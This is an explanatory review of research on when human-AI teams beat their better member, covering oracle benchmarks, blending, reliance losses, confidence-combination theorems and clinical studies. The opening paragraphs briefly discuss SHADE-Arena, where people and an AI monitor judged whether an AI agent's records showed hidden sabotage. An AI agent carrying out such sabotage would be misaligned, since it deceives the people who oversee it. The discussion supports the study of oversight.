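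This matters for SHADE-Arena, the most promising-looking row in the table of sources. Participants read a record of an AI agent at work and said whether its behavior was suspicious. The AI was wrong on 27 of the 64 records, and people were right on 14 of those 27. Guessing by coin flip would be expected to get 13 or 14 right. People scored 42.2% overall, which is below the score expected from coin flips.

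Xu and colleagues see a great opportunity here because people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the records. They read the disagreements and found that people noticed behavior resembling everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. That pattern would be useful if it held on new records. But two coin flips would differ half the time, and 14 questions are too few to show that people contributed more than chance.

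The headroom on FACTS Search is smaller but easier to believe, because participants had to type in an answer and a guess would rarely be right. People still found the answer to 11 of the 24 questions that the AI got wrong. Three of the best rule's four extra right answers also came from FACTS Search.

### An oracle for numbers

When the answers are numbers, such as house prices, the oracle takes whichever estimate, the human's or the AI's, has the smaller error on each case. Its score is the average of those smaller errors. The error can be measured with any loss, which is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse.

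*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes that a team must beat the oracle combination to achieve complementarity, whereas the usual definition only requires a lower average error than that of its better member.

Beating the oracle is at least as strict a benchmark as beating the better member of the team. On every case, the oracle's error is the smaller of the human's and the AI's errors, so its average error can't exceed either member's average. Any team that beats the oracle has therefore also beaten its better member. The two benchmarks are equal only if one member is at least as good as the other on every case.

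Suppose two houses are each worth $500,000:

| | Error on house 1 | Error on house 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $0 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| AI | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Team | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Oracle | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The team achieves strong complementarity, because $20,000 is less than $30,000. On each house, though, one member's estimate was better than the team's. Ferrario argues that the stricter benchmark suits work like medical diagnosis, where a good average can hide a patient for whom one member had the better answer. Ferrario accepts the usual benchmark where the realistic alternative is to use a single member for every case.

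Ferrario also proves that a team can never beat the oracle if it always chooses one of the two available answers. Even a doctor who picked the right opinion every time would only tie with the oracle, and so would not achieve complementarity under the stricter benchmark. Ferrario describes this as optimal selection that adds nothing beyond the available predictions.

The oracle is a poor pass mark for a deployment decision because no hospital could adopt it. It is more useful as a measure of how much improvement was still possible.

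### Blending can beat it

The ceiling applies to rules that choose between the two answers, but a rule that blends them can sometimes do better. If the human values a house at $460,000, the AI values it at $540,000 and the true price is $500,000, the oracle is off by $40,000 and the average is exactly right.

Blending beats the oracle on a case only if the two errors point in opposite directions, or if the blend goes beyond both estimates. For squared errors, Ferrario gives the best fixed weight. If h is the human's estimate, m the AI's and y the truth, the human's estimate should get the weight

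w = Σ(h − m)(y − m) / Σ(h − m)²

with the sums running over all cases, and the AI's estimate should get 1 − w. (If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best weight is 0 or 1.) The numerator is positive when the human tends to disagree with the AI in the direction of the truth. If the human's disagreements carry no such information, w is 0 and the best blend is the AI alone.

Blending works differently for probabilities. If the AI gives a 60% chance of disease and the doctor gives 80%, the truth is either 0% or 100%, so any blend between the two is further from the truth than the closer opinion. Ferrario proves that no such blend can beat the oracle on yes-or-no questions, under any loss that never penalizes putting more probability on the true answer. A rule can escape this limit by moving beyond both opinions, for example to 90%, on the grounds that two separate signs of disease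 are stronger evidence than one, but this helps only if the signs really are separate.

### Answers that neither member had

A team that talks can also exceed the ceiling, because the oracle uses only the answers that the human and the AI gave separately. On a question with several options, they may give two different wrong answers, and comparing reasons may lead them to a third, correct answer. This is harder on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same, so the team would have to overturn a shared mistake.

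In the study by Xu and colleagues, the questions with low AI confidence included 11 from Humanity's Last Exam. The majority human answer and the AI's answer were both wrong on all 11, so the oracle scored 0%. People who saw the AI's two best answers got two of the questions right. A separate group, for whom the AI had split each question into smaller ones, also got two right. The two that this group got right were about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles, and in both cases a smaller question gave people something to look up.

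Two questions are very little evidence, and different people answered with and without assistance, so some of the difference may come from individual knowledge or luck. An assisted majority can pass the oracle on a few questions and still fall well short of it overall. Across all 122 questions, the assisted majority scored 38.5%, compared with 53.3% for the unassisted oracle.

### Splitting the potential in two

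Hemmer and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *European Journal of Information Systems* in 2025, built this distinction into a formal scheme. They start from the better member's average error, which is everything that a perfect team could remove, and call it the complementarity potential. They then divide it into two parts. If e is the error on a case of the member who is better overall, and f is the other member's error on the same case, then:

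- Inherent potential = the average of max(0, e − f)
- Collaborative potential = the average of min(e, f)

The inherent potential is what the team could gain by using the weaker member's answer wherever it is better. The collaborative potential is the remaining error, which the team could remove only by producing a new answer. Together they equal the average of e. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the inherent potential is the headroom, O − max(H, A), and the collaborative potential is 1 − O.

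In their illustration of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both get the same 5 wrong. The complementarity potential is therefore 13 cases, 8 inherent and 5 collaborative.

The scheme then splits a real team's gain, called the complementarity effect, into two parts. The inherent effect counts improvements on the better member, up to the quality of the other member's answer. The collaborative effect counts improvements beyond both members, minus every case where the team did worse than its better member. In the illustration, the team takes the human's answer on 3 of the 8 cases that only the human got right, correctly answers 3 of the 5 that both had missed, and gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. The inherent effect is 3, the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1, and the team makes 9 errors instead of the AI's 13.

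The label "collaborative" is a little misleading because it also covers ordinary bad choices. A person who sticks with a wrong answer when the AI is correct lowers the collaborative effect, even though no new answer is involved. The inherent effect includes only gains, so its share of the inherent potential is usually higher than the capture rate, which subtracts the losses.

### Two ways to create headroom

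Hemmer and colleagues trace headroom to two sources. The human and the AI may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. The researchers ran an experiment on each source.

In the experiment on information, 101 online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI was a conventional statistical model that predicted prices from the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group had only these facts, while the other also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Everyone gave an initial estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one, so the researchers could calculate the oracle for each person.

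In the experiment on processing, 144 participants sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as airplanes and dogs. Roughly half worked with an ordinary image classifier. The rest worked with a "complementary" classifier, which was also trained on people's answers to make it more accurate on images that people find hard. The researchers chose the 15 images so that each classifier got exactly four wrong.

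The table shows the average error in thousands of dollars for the houses and the percentage of wrong answers for the images. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | Houses, no photo | Houses, photo | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 251 | 201 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| AI alone | 163 | 163 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Team | 160 | 148 | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| Oracle | 120 | 101 | 20.3 | 1.9 |
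| Inherent potential | 43 | 62 | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Inherent effect | 14 | 28 | 3.7 | 22.0 |
| Collaborative effect | −11 | −13 | −1.8 | −9.9 |
| Capture rate | 7% | 24% | 30% | 49% |

The photo made people more accurate on their own and increased the headroom from $43,000 to $62,000. The team's small lead over the AI was not statistically significant without the photo, but it was about $15,000 and clearly significant with it. The team therefore achieved strong complementarity with the photo, even though the people in it were much less accurate than the AI.

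On the images, H and A were a poor guide to the ceiling. People and the AI had almost the same solo scores in both conditions, but the oracle's error was 20.3% with the ordinary classifier and 1.9% with the complementary one. If errors had been independent, it would have been about 8%. The ordinary classifier tended to fail on the same images as people, and the complementary classifier on different ones. Both teams significantly outperformed the AI alone, by 2 points with the ordinary classifier and 12 with the complementary one.

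People who see an AI fail on easy images may stop trusting it on hard ones, so the extra potential could have gone unused. There was some sign of this, as the collaborative effect was much more negative with the complementary classifier, but the gains were far larger than the losses. Participants realized 89% of the inherent potential with the complementary classifier and 58% with the ordinary one. The share realized also rose from 34% to 45% when people had the photographs.

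The collaborative effect was negative in all four conditions. The average team estimate was more accurate than both the average human estimate and the AI's for only 3 of the 15 houses. So the oracle was also a ceiling in practice in these experiments. Discussion was unlikely to lift the teams above it, because the AI gave an answer but no reasons.

Both experiments used only 15 cases, and the choice of images favored the complementary classifier. On the full test set, the complementary classifier was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. An organization that trained its AI this way would lose about 7 percentage points of solo accuracy to get errors that people can correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of those errors people do correct.

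## What lets a real team rise above its better member?

A real team can beat its better member only if it can tell when the weaker member is right. The oracle knows the truth, but a real team has to rely on other information, such as how confident each member is or what the human has seen that the AI has not.

### A thousand yes-or-no cases

Suppose a human and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

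| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 600 | 100 |
| **Human wrong** | 200 | 100 |

The human scores 70%, the AI 80% and the oracle 90%, so the headroom is 10 points.

On the 700 cases where the human and the AI agree, a rule that uses only their two answers should accept the shared answer, which is right 600 times. On the 300 cases where they disagree, the AI is right 200 times. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the AI is right in two out of three disagreements whether it answered yes or no, so the rule does best by always following the AI, which scores 80%. The human is right in the other 100 disagreements, but the rule can't identify them from the two answers alone.

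If the errors lean in one direction, the answers alone can be enough for the team to beat its better member. Suppose the AI raises many false alarms. In 150 cases the AI answers yes and the human answers no, and the human is right in 90 of them. In another 150 the AI answers no and the human answers yes, and the human is right in only 10. A rule that answers yes only when both do, which Campagner and colleagues call "diagnostic skepticism", gets 830 cases right. These are the 600 that both members get right, plus 90 from the first group of disagreements and 140 from the second.

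When errors are symmetric again, the team can gain from a signal such as low confidence on the AI's part. Suppose the signal marks 120 of the 300 disagreements, and the human is right on 70 of those 120. A rule that follows the human on the marked cases and the AI on the rest gets 600 + 70 + 150 = 820 cases right, or 82%, which is a gain of a fifth of the headroom.

A signal like this helps only if the human is right on more than half of the marked cases. Without the signal, the human was right on a third of the disagreements. If the human were right on 55 of 120 marked cases, the signal would be informative but wouldn't help, because the AI would be right on the other 65.

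More generally, the signal must be more common among the cases only the human gets right than among the cases only the AI gets right, and the ratio of those two rates must exceed the number of AI-only cases divided by the number of human-only cases. Here there are 200 AI-only cases and 100 human-only cases, so the signal must be more than 2 times as common among the human's. It marks 70% of the human's cases and 25% of the AI's, which makes it 2.8 times as common. In Xu and colleagues' 952 questions, only the AI was right on 266 and only the human on 85, so a signal would need to be more than 3.1 times as common.

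### The best possible use of what is known

The 82% in the example is the highest score any rule could achieve with the information actually available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "rational benchmark". It is the score of a decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in such circumstances, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The paper's "rational baseline" is the score of the same decision-maker without any case-by-case information, which equals the better member's score.

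In the example, the baseline is 80%, the benchmark 82% and the oracle 90%. A team scoring 81% would capture a tenth of the headroom between the baseline and the oracle, but half of the achievable gain between the baseline and the benchmark.

Guo and colleagues introduced the benchmark because the usual definition of "appropriate reliance" leads to contradictions. By that definition, people should follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which only an oracle could always do. When a team scores below the AI alone, people seem to have relied on the AI too little. But when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people relied on it too much.

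Their alternative splits a team's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose a team in the example keeps the human's answer in 150 of the 300 disagreements and is right on 60 of them, then follows the AI in the other 150 and is right on 110. It gets 600 + 60 + 110 = 770 cases right, 50 short of the benchmark.

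To find the reliance loss, we can work out how many cases a perfectly informed chooser would get right if it had to keep the human's answer 150 times. It would keep the human's answer on the 120 marked cases and 30 others, and get 800 right. So 20 of the 50 lost cases come from siding with the human too often, and the other 30 come from siding with the human on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The teams had beaten both members but were still far below the benchmark. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this caused very little of the loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. Explanations that raise or lower people's overall trust in the AI would therefore have done little good, whereas help in spotting its bad answers could have improved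 the teams' results a lot.

They reached a different conclusion about Lai and Tan's earlier study of fake hotel reviews. The benchmark was barely above the AI's own score, so even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human's answers. The study was therefore poorly suited to finding strong complementarity, however well its participants performed.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because in many experiments each case, such as a particular text, is unique, so nobody can observe how often the human is right "in such circumstances". Guo and colleagues therefore use an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound treats every case as its own circumstance, so the imaginary decision-maker knows the answer and the bound amounts to the oracle. The lower bound groups similar cases together. Their main figures use the upper bound, which exaggerates the room for improvement,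 but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also uses benchmarks of this kind. It measures how much information the human's decisions contain that the AI's decisions do not use, and vice versa, so that designers can target the unused information.

### Trust has to follow the errors

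Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that under certain assumptions a team can beat the AI only if its rule for combining judgments gives the human more weight on some cases than on others. They divide cases into groups. Within each group, the human and the algorithm each have a fixed average error, and the team's average error is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the human can differ between groups.

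Under these assumptions, the team can't beat its better member in any of three situations:

- The weight on the human is the same in every group.
- Neither member's error varies from group to group.
- One member is at least as good as the other in every group.

The reason is easiest to see with right-or-wrong answers. Let h and a be the accuracies of the human and the AI in a group, and w the weight on the human. The team's accuracy in the group is a + w(h − a). Averaging over all cases, the team beats the AI only if the average of w(h − a) is positive. When the AI is the better member, that condition becomes

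Cov(w, h − a) > (A − H) × (average of w)

The covariance on the left measures how strongly the weight on the human rises where the human has the advantage. The right side is the loss from giving weight to the weaker member. In the 1,000-case example, w is 1 on the 120 marked cases and 0 elsewhere, so the right side is 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012. The covariance is 0.032, and the difference of 0.02 is the two-point gain. If w is the same in every case, the covariance is zero, which is why copying the AI at random can't produce strong complementarity.

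Donahue and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented example in which doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. The patients fall into two equal groups.

| | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctors | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
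| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats the algorithm by 0.05. If the weights and average errors stay the same, but the doctors' errors are 1 on group 1 and 0.5 on group 2 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the team's error rises to 0.53. The doctors are still better on group 2, but not by enough for the team to beat the algorithm. If the doctors also trust themselves mostly on group 1 (a weight of 0.9, against 0.1 on group 2), the team's error is 0.79, worse than either member's.

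Both members can do worse on the same patients and still complement each other. In another of their examples, the doctors and the algorithm both do worse on group 1 (1.48 for the doctors and 0.53 for the algorithm) than on group 2 (0.02 and 0.47), yet the team reaches 0.45. Complementarity requires the doctors' advantage over the algorithm to vary between groups, and it varies as much here as in the table.

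But patients in group 2 of the table were better off with unaided doctors, whose error was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that no team in their model can beat both members and also reduce the error for every group. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctors in every group, and the third impossibility would apply. At best, the error stays the same for patients whom doctors diagnose well, and only if doctors ignore the algorithm completely for them.

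The model leaves out any team that does better within a group than both of its members, for example by working out a new answer together.

### No fixed rule is safe everywhere

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that no rule for setting the weights by confidence, such as following the more confident member, is safe on every task, even if both members are perfectly calibrated.

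"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" covers yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that turns two members' probabilities into one answer. It calls a rule "reliable" if the rule never scores below the less accurate member, whatever the task, which is a much lower bar than strong complementarity. The paper proves that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

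Sixteen invented cases show how a sensible rule fails.

| Cases | Truth | Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 12 | yes | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 25% |

Both members are calibrated. The human gives an 80% probability of yes to 15 cases, 12 of which are yes, and the AI gives a 25% probability of yes to four cases, one of which is yes. Alone, the human gets 13 cases right and the AI gets 15.

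On the first three cases, the human is more confident than the AI, since 80% is further from 50% than 25% is. A rule that follows the more confident member answers yes and is wrong all three times, so it also scores 13. A rule that averages the two probabilities gets 52.5% and makes the same mistake.

If we add 16 more cases in which the human and the AI swap roles, each member is right on 28 of the 32 cases, and the team is right on 26 under either rule. The team does worse than either member, although neither member misjudged its own reliability.

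The human's 80% was accurate over all 15 cases where it applied, but on the three where the AI gave 25%, the human was always wrong. A combination rule needs to use how reliable one member is given the other's opinion, but calibration only describes how reliable each member is on its own. The general proof works the same way. For any rule that sometimes overrules each member, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg build a task for each member on which overruling that member is a mistake, and then join the tasks together.

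The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, so following the more confident member may still work on a given task, and on many tasks it will. Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that synergy is "generally impossible" for uniform rules based only on the members' accuracies. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Under squared error, for instance, averaging the two members' probabilities never does worse than the worse member.

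Peng and colleagues identify two ways a team can outperform its better member. The members' judgments can be independent, though nobody can ensure this with a human and an AI. Or the team can learn from past cases how the two behave together, which requires records of both answers and the correct one. People can learn some of this themselves if they get feedback after each case, but Berger and colleagues found that few experiments provide that feedback.

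The exception for certainty also suggests a safe arrangement in which one member makes all the decisions and the other steps in only for mistakes it is certain about. But 95% confidence isn't enough for the guarantee.

### How much can confidence add?

A team that knows how its members behave together can combine their confidence with Bayes' rule. For example, the human's evidence might make yes four times as likely as no, while the AI's makes no twice as likely as yes. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favor of yes. If they overlap, the team has to count the shared part only once.

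Signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, can be used to calculate how much this can gain. It assumes each member has a noisy internal reading that is higher on average when the truth is yes. The readings for yes cases and no cases follow two bell curves whose centers are d standard deviations apart. If yes and no are equally common, a member who answers yes when the reading is above the midpoint between the centers has accuracy Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d of 1.05, and 80% to a d of 1.68.

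Let r be the correlation between the two members' readings once the truth is fixed, and assume that the readings are jointly normal. The best possible combination then has a sensitivity D given by

D² = (d_H² + d_A² − 2r·d_H·d_A) / (1 − r²)

and an accuracy of Φ(D/2). For a human at 70% and an AI at 80%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between readings (r) | Best possible combination | Oracle |
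|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.38 | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.62 | 80.0% | 86.9% |

The third row matches the counts in the 1,000-case example. If confidence followed this model, even a flawless rule would gain only 0.8 points in that example, or 8% of the headroom. A capture rate as low as the one Xu and colleagues found therefore doesn't prove that the rule was badly designed. The signal in the example gained two points, so it would have to come from something more informative than ordinary confidence.

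The gain disappears when r equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, d_H/d_A, which is 0.62 here. At that point the human's reading adds nothing to the AI's. The further apart the two members are in accuracy, the lower this correlation is, so the less their readings can overlap before the gain disappears.

Guo, Wu and Yiu claim a stronger result in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint from May 2026. They argue that no rule based on the two answers and the two confidence levels can beat the better member unless the error correlation, ρ, is below a threshold ρ*. They put ρ* at roughly the members' shared accuracy when the members are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance. For questions with K options, they divide the threshold by √(K − 1). (This Guo and Wu are not the ones behind the rational benchmark.)

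The formulas don't support a claim this strong. Guo, Wu and Yiu give a threshold of 0.8 for two members who are both 80% accurate. That accuracy is far from chance, and their full formula gives 0.8² / 0.2 = 3.2, a value no correlation can reach. They also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, although their approximate threshold rises with accuracy. For two independent members at 80%, their formula for the best team gives about 98%, but the oracle would score only 96%, and the signal detection model puts the true maximum at about 88%.

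The impossibility claim has a deeper problem, which is that the formula for D² gives some gain, however small, at every r below 1 if the two members are equally accurate. On that reading of the model, there is no threshold. Guo, Wu and Yiu note that their formula is exact only near chance and refer to an extended version for other cases. Until they prove the threshold for those cases, it is best treated as a rule of thumb that high error correlation leaves little to gain.

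Their data do fit the rule of thumb. They paired 145 people with 20 AI models on images from 16 categories and analyzed 4,000 pairs. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average from combining, and the other 1,847 gained 0.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

The images come from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, whose 2022 paper *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* presents a model that combines human and machine predictions. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe the model as showing that low error correlation is necessary but not sufficient for complementarity. In their own comparison on the pairs below the threshold, always following the AI scored 78.4%, a Bayesian average of the two members scored 81.8%, and a rule that weights each member's confidence scored 82.3%. The theory identifies these pairs as promising, so the gains for a typical pair would be smaller.

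The theorem doesn't apply to teams that deliberate and reach an answer that neither member had.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining evidence can also lead to an answer that neither member would give alone. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor treats only if the probability is above 50%. The doctor's findings multiply the odds of disease by 50, which raises the probability to 5%, so the doctor doesn't treat. The AI has different evidence of the same strength, so it wouldn't recommend treatment either. If the two sets of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2,500 and raise the probability to 71%.

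*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that an AI can be far more valuable as an assistant than alone. It can also be far less valuable. If the AI's evidence is the same as the doctor's, the probability of illness is still 5%, but a doctor who doesn't realize this will raise the estimate to 71% and treat a patient who almost certainly isn't ill.

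They call this mistake "correlation neglect", and Agarwal and colleagues found it among radiologists. In their framework, the benefit of assistance is the marginal value of the AI's information, meaning how much it would improve decisions if the human used it perfectly, minus a penalty for how the human actually uses it. Assistance makes decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

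How the two compare depends on information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Amin and colleagues work out the consequences for a human who ignores overlap entirely:

- With low overlap, the human always gains from seeing the AI's advice.
- With intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the human worse, and only advice from a sufficiently capable one helps.
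- With high overlap, the assisted human is never the best choice.

An AI that is accurate because it has learned to read the same evidence as the expert may therefore be a worse assistant than a less accurate AI with different evidence. This result comes from a model, and real people presumably differ in how much they neglect the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. But it is a reason to ask what information an AI has that its user lacks before asking how accurate it is.

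### Corrections and corruptions in seven clinical studies

These results describe what a team could do with its information. Campagner and colleagues study what real teams do by counting how each disagreement between the human and the AI ends. "Human Correction" holds if the team is right more often than wrong when it keeps the human's answer, and "Algorithmic Correction" holds if the same is true when it adopts the AI's answer.

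They prove that if a team always accepts an answer its members agree on, it achieves strong complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If one member is more accurate, only the condition for overruling that member needs checking.

Some teams change answers on which both members agree. To outperform its better member, such a team needs each margin of corrections over corruptions to exceed the number of right shared answers it made wrong minus the number of wrong ones it corrected.

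They then apply the conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five studies, real in two) and gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns of the table count the disagreements in which clinicians kept their first diagnosis and those in which they switched.

| Study | H | A | T | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Adopted AI's answer: right / wrong |
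|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
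| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

All seven teams scored above the unaided clinicians. Only the last three beat both members, and in all three the clinicians were the better member. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split in their meta-analysis. The largest gain, on the X-rays, comes from only 12 images and 288 readings, so it is the least certain.

The theorems restate the definition of strong complementarity in terms of these counts, so they hold for any data and the seven studies can't test them. The counts are still useful for diagnosis. In the first four studies, clinicians did much more good than harm when they switched their answers, and the damage came from the cases where they kept their original answers.

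Campagner and colleagues call this failure a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so that the team loses the human's contribution. But in their own data, clinicians facing a stronger AI were at least as willing to stand by a correct diagnosis as those in the three successful studies. In the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% to 90% in the successful studies.

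Clinicians also stood by their own wrong answers. In the knee MRI study, they kept their answer in 87% of disagreements with the AI, including 84% of those in which the AI was right. They would have scored 80% by always accepting the AI's answer. The four studies suggest that clinicians couldn't tell their good objections from their bad ones and objected too often. Asking for their diagnosis before showing them the AI's answer may have encouraged them to object, since people tend to stick to an opinion they have already given.

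People can benefit from an AI without relying on it well in every respect. In the colitis study, when clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 174 of 519 cases, about a third. The team still beat both members, partly because clinicians correctly rejected the AI's answer 494 times.

In the colorectal study, clinicians also changed some answers that the AI had agreed with. They corrected 245 mistakes that they and the AI had both made, and changed 173 answers that both had right to wrong ones. The net gain of 72 cases is a fifth of the team's improvement over unaided clinicians. A rule that only chose between the clinician's answer and the AI's could not have produced it.

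### Where useful differences come from

A team can outperform its better member only if the human and the AI differ in ways that make them wrong on different cases. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys research in psychology, machine learning (ML) and human-computer interaction for these differences and groups them by the stage of a decision at which they arise.

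| Stage | How humans and AI can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Their goals, and what they take the outcome to be | A hospital tool predicted the cost of patients' care when doctors cared about patients' needs |
| Input | The information about the case, and past experience | A doctor sees how a patient looks and moves |
| Processing | Their models of the world, how they perceive the case, and how they search for an answer | People reason about causes, while models find statistical patterns and notice small differences in numbers |
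| Output | The actions open to them, how they explain themselves, how they express uncertainty, consistency and speed | A call screener can phone someone for more facts, while a model can only score the case |

Not all of these differences create headroom. An AI's speed saves time but doesn't make it easier to find the cases that only the human gets right. A difference in goals can make a person look inaccurate when they are answering a different question. For example, a banker may consider a long relationship with a client as well as the risk of default.

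Different information is the most promising kind of difference between a person and an AI, because the person can often tell when they know something the AI doesn't. A doctor who has examined her patients knows which findings the AI never received, so she can overrule it in those cases and accept its judgment in the others. Differences in how the two process the same information are harder to use, because a person who interprets an image differently from the AI has no obvious way of knowing which interpretation is better.

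Rastogi and colleagues also distinguish two forms of complementarity. It is "across-instance" when the human decides some cases and the AI others, and "within-instance" when both contribute to the same decision. They simulated a human and an AI predicting an outcome determined by ten features, some visible to both and the rest divided between them. As the two shared more features, the best combination blended their predictions less and relied more on one or the other for each case. When both saw all ten features, combining their predictions brought no gain.

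That suggests deciding jointly when team members have different information and dividing the cases when their information mostly overlaps. But the simulation used the true outcome to choose the best weights for each case, so its gains are an upper bound, like the oracle's. A team that had to choose its weights beforehand would gain less.

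## Is beating both on accuracy still the right goal when the AI is far better?

However well a human and an AI complement each other, the team can't gain more over the AI than the AI's error rate. For a rule that chooses between their two answers, the ceiling is the oracle's lead over the AI. If q is the share of the AI's errors on which the human is right, that lead is

O − A = q(1 − A) ≤ 1 − A

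If an AI scores 98%, a human-AI team can beat it by at most two points. A team that chooses between the human's answer and the AI's can gain both points only if the human is right every time the AI is wrong. Working out a new answer together can't raise the gain above 1 − A, where A is the AI's accuracy, because no team can score above 100%.

People fall well short of that limit. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, unaided people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. The table assumes a q of 37% and a team that captures half the headroom, which is about the best capture rate in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula.

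| AI's accuracy | Limit on the gain (1 − A) | Headroom at q = 37% | Gain at half the headroom | Decisions per arm to detect that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 10 points | 3.7 | 1.85 | 3,800 |
| 98% | 2 points | 0.74 | 0.37 | 20,000 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.19 | 0.09 | 83,000 |

q could also change as the AI improves. If the cases it still gets wrong are hard for everyone, q will fall and the gains will shrink faster than in the table.

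When the AI is very accurate, failing the strong test is poor evidence of how well the people in the team do their part, because even a superb team might improve on the AI by too little for any affordable experiment to detect.

Weak complementarity, by contrast, is too easy to meet when the AI is far better, because a person can meet it by copying the AI occasionally. If a person scores 70% alone and the AI scores 98%, a team at 85% beats the person by 15 points but is 13 points less accurate than the AI alone. Weak complementarity is still the right test where the rules bar automation, but when the AI is this accurate, a large lead over the human alone is mostly evidence that the AI is good.

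### Rare and severe errors

A referee of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues thought average performance was the wrong thing to measure. In the review file that Nature Human Behaviour published, the referee accepted that algorithms can outperform people on average at predicting who will reoffend on bail or at reading medical images, but wrote that society insists on human involvement in such work "because we are worried about tail performance", meaning errors in unusual cases. The referee also gave the example of software, where an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a system. The referee expected that teams would rarely beat the AI on average as the technology progressed, but did not think this would end human supervision.

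The journal's editors specifically asked Vaccaro and colleagues to address this point. In response, the researchers added a passage recommending composite measures that include the expected cost of different kinds of error. They also argued that comparison with the human alone is appropriate in high-stakes settings.

A numerical example shows that only the cost measure answers the objection. Return to the 10,000 cases in which the AI scores 88% and the team 86%. Suppose that 60 of the AI's 1,200 errors are severe, against only 10 of the team's 1,400. Unaided people make 2,000 errors, of which, say, 30 are severe. If a severe error costs as much as k ordinary ones, the total costs, counted in ordinary errors, are:

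- AI alone: 1,140 + 60k
- Team: 1,390 + 10k
- Human alone: 1,970 + 30k

The team makes 250 more ordinary errors than the AI and 50 fewer severe ones. If a severe error is as bad as k ordinary ones, the team's errors do less total harm than the AI's when 50k > 250, or k > 5.

| Cost of a severe error (k) | AI alone | Team | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 2,120 |
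| 20 | 2,340 | 1,590 | 2,570 |
| 100 | 7,140 | 2,390 | 4,970 |

When k is above 5, the team beats both members on cost but not on accuracy. By the same definition, it therefore achieves strong complementarity on cost but not on accuracy.

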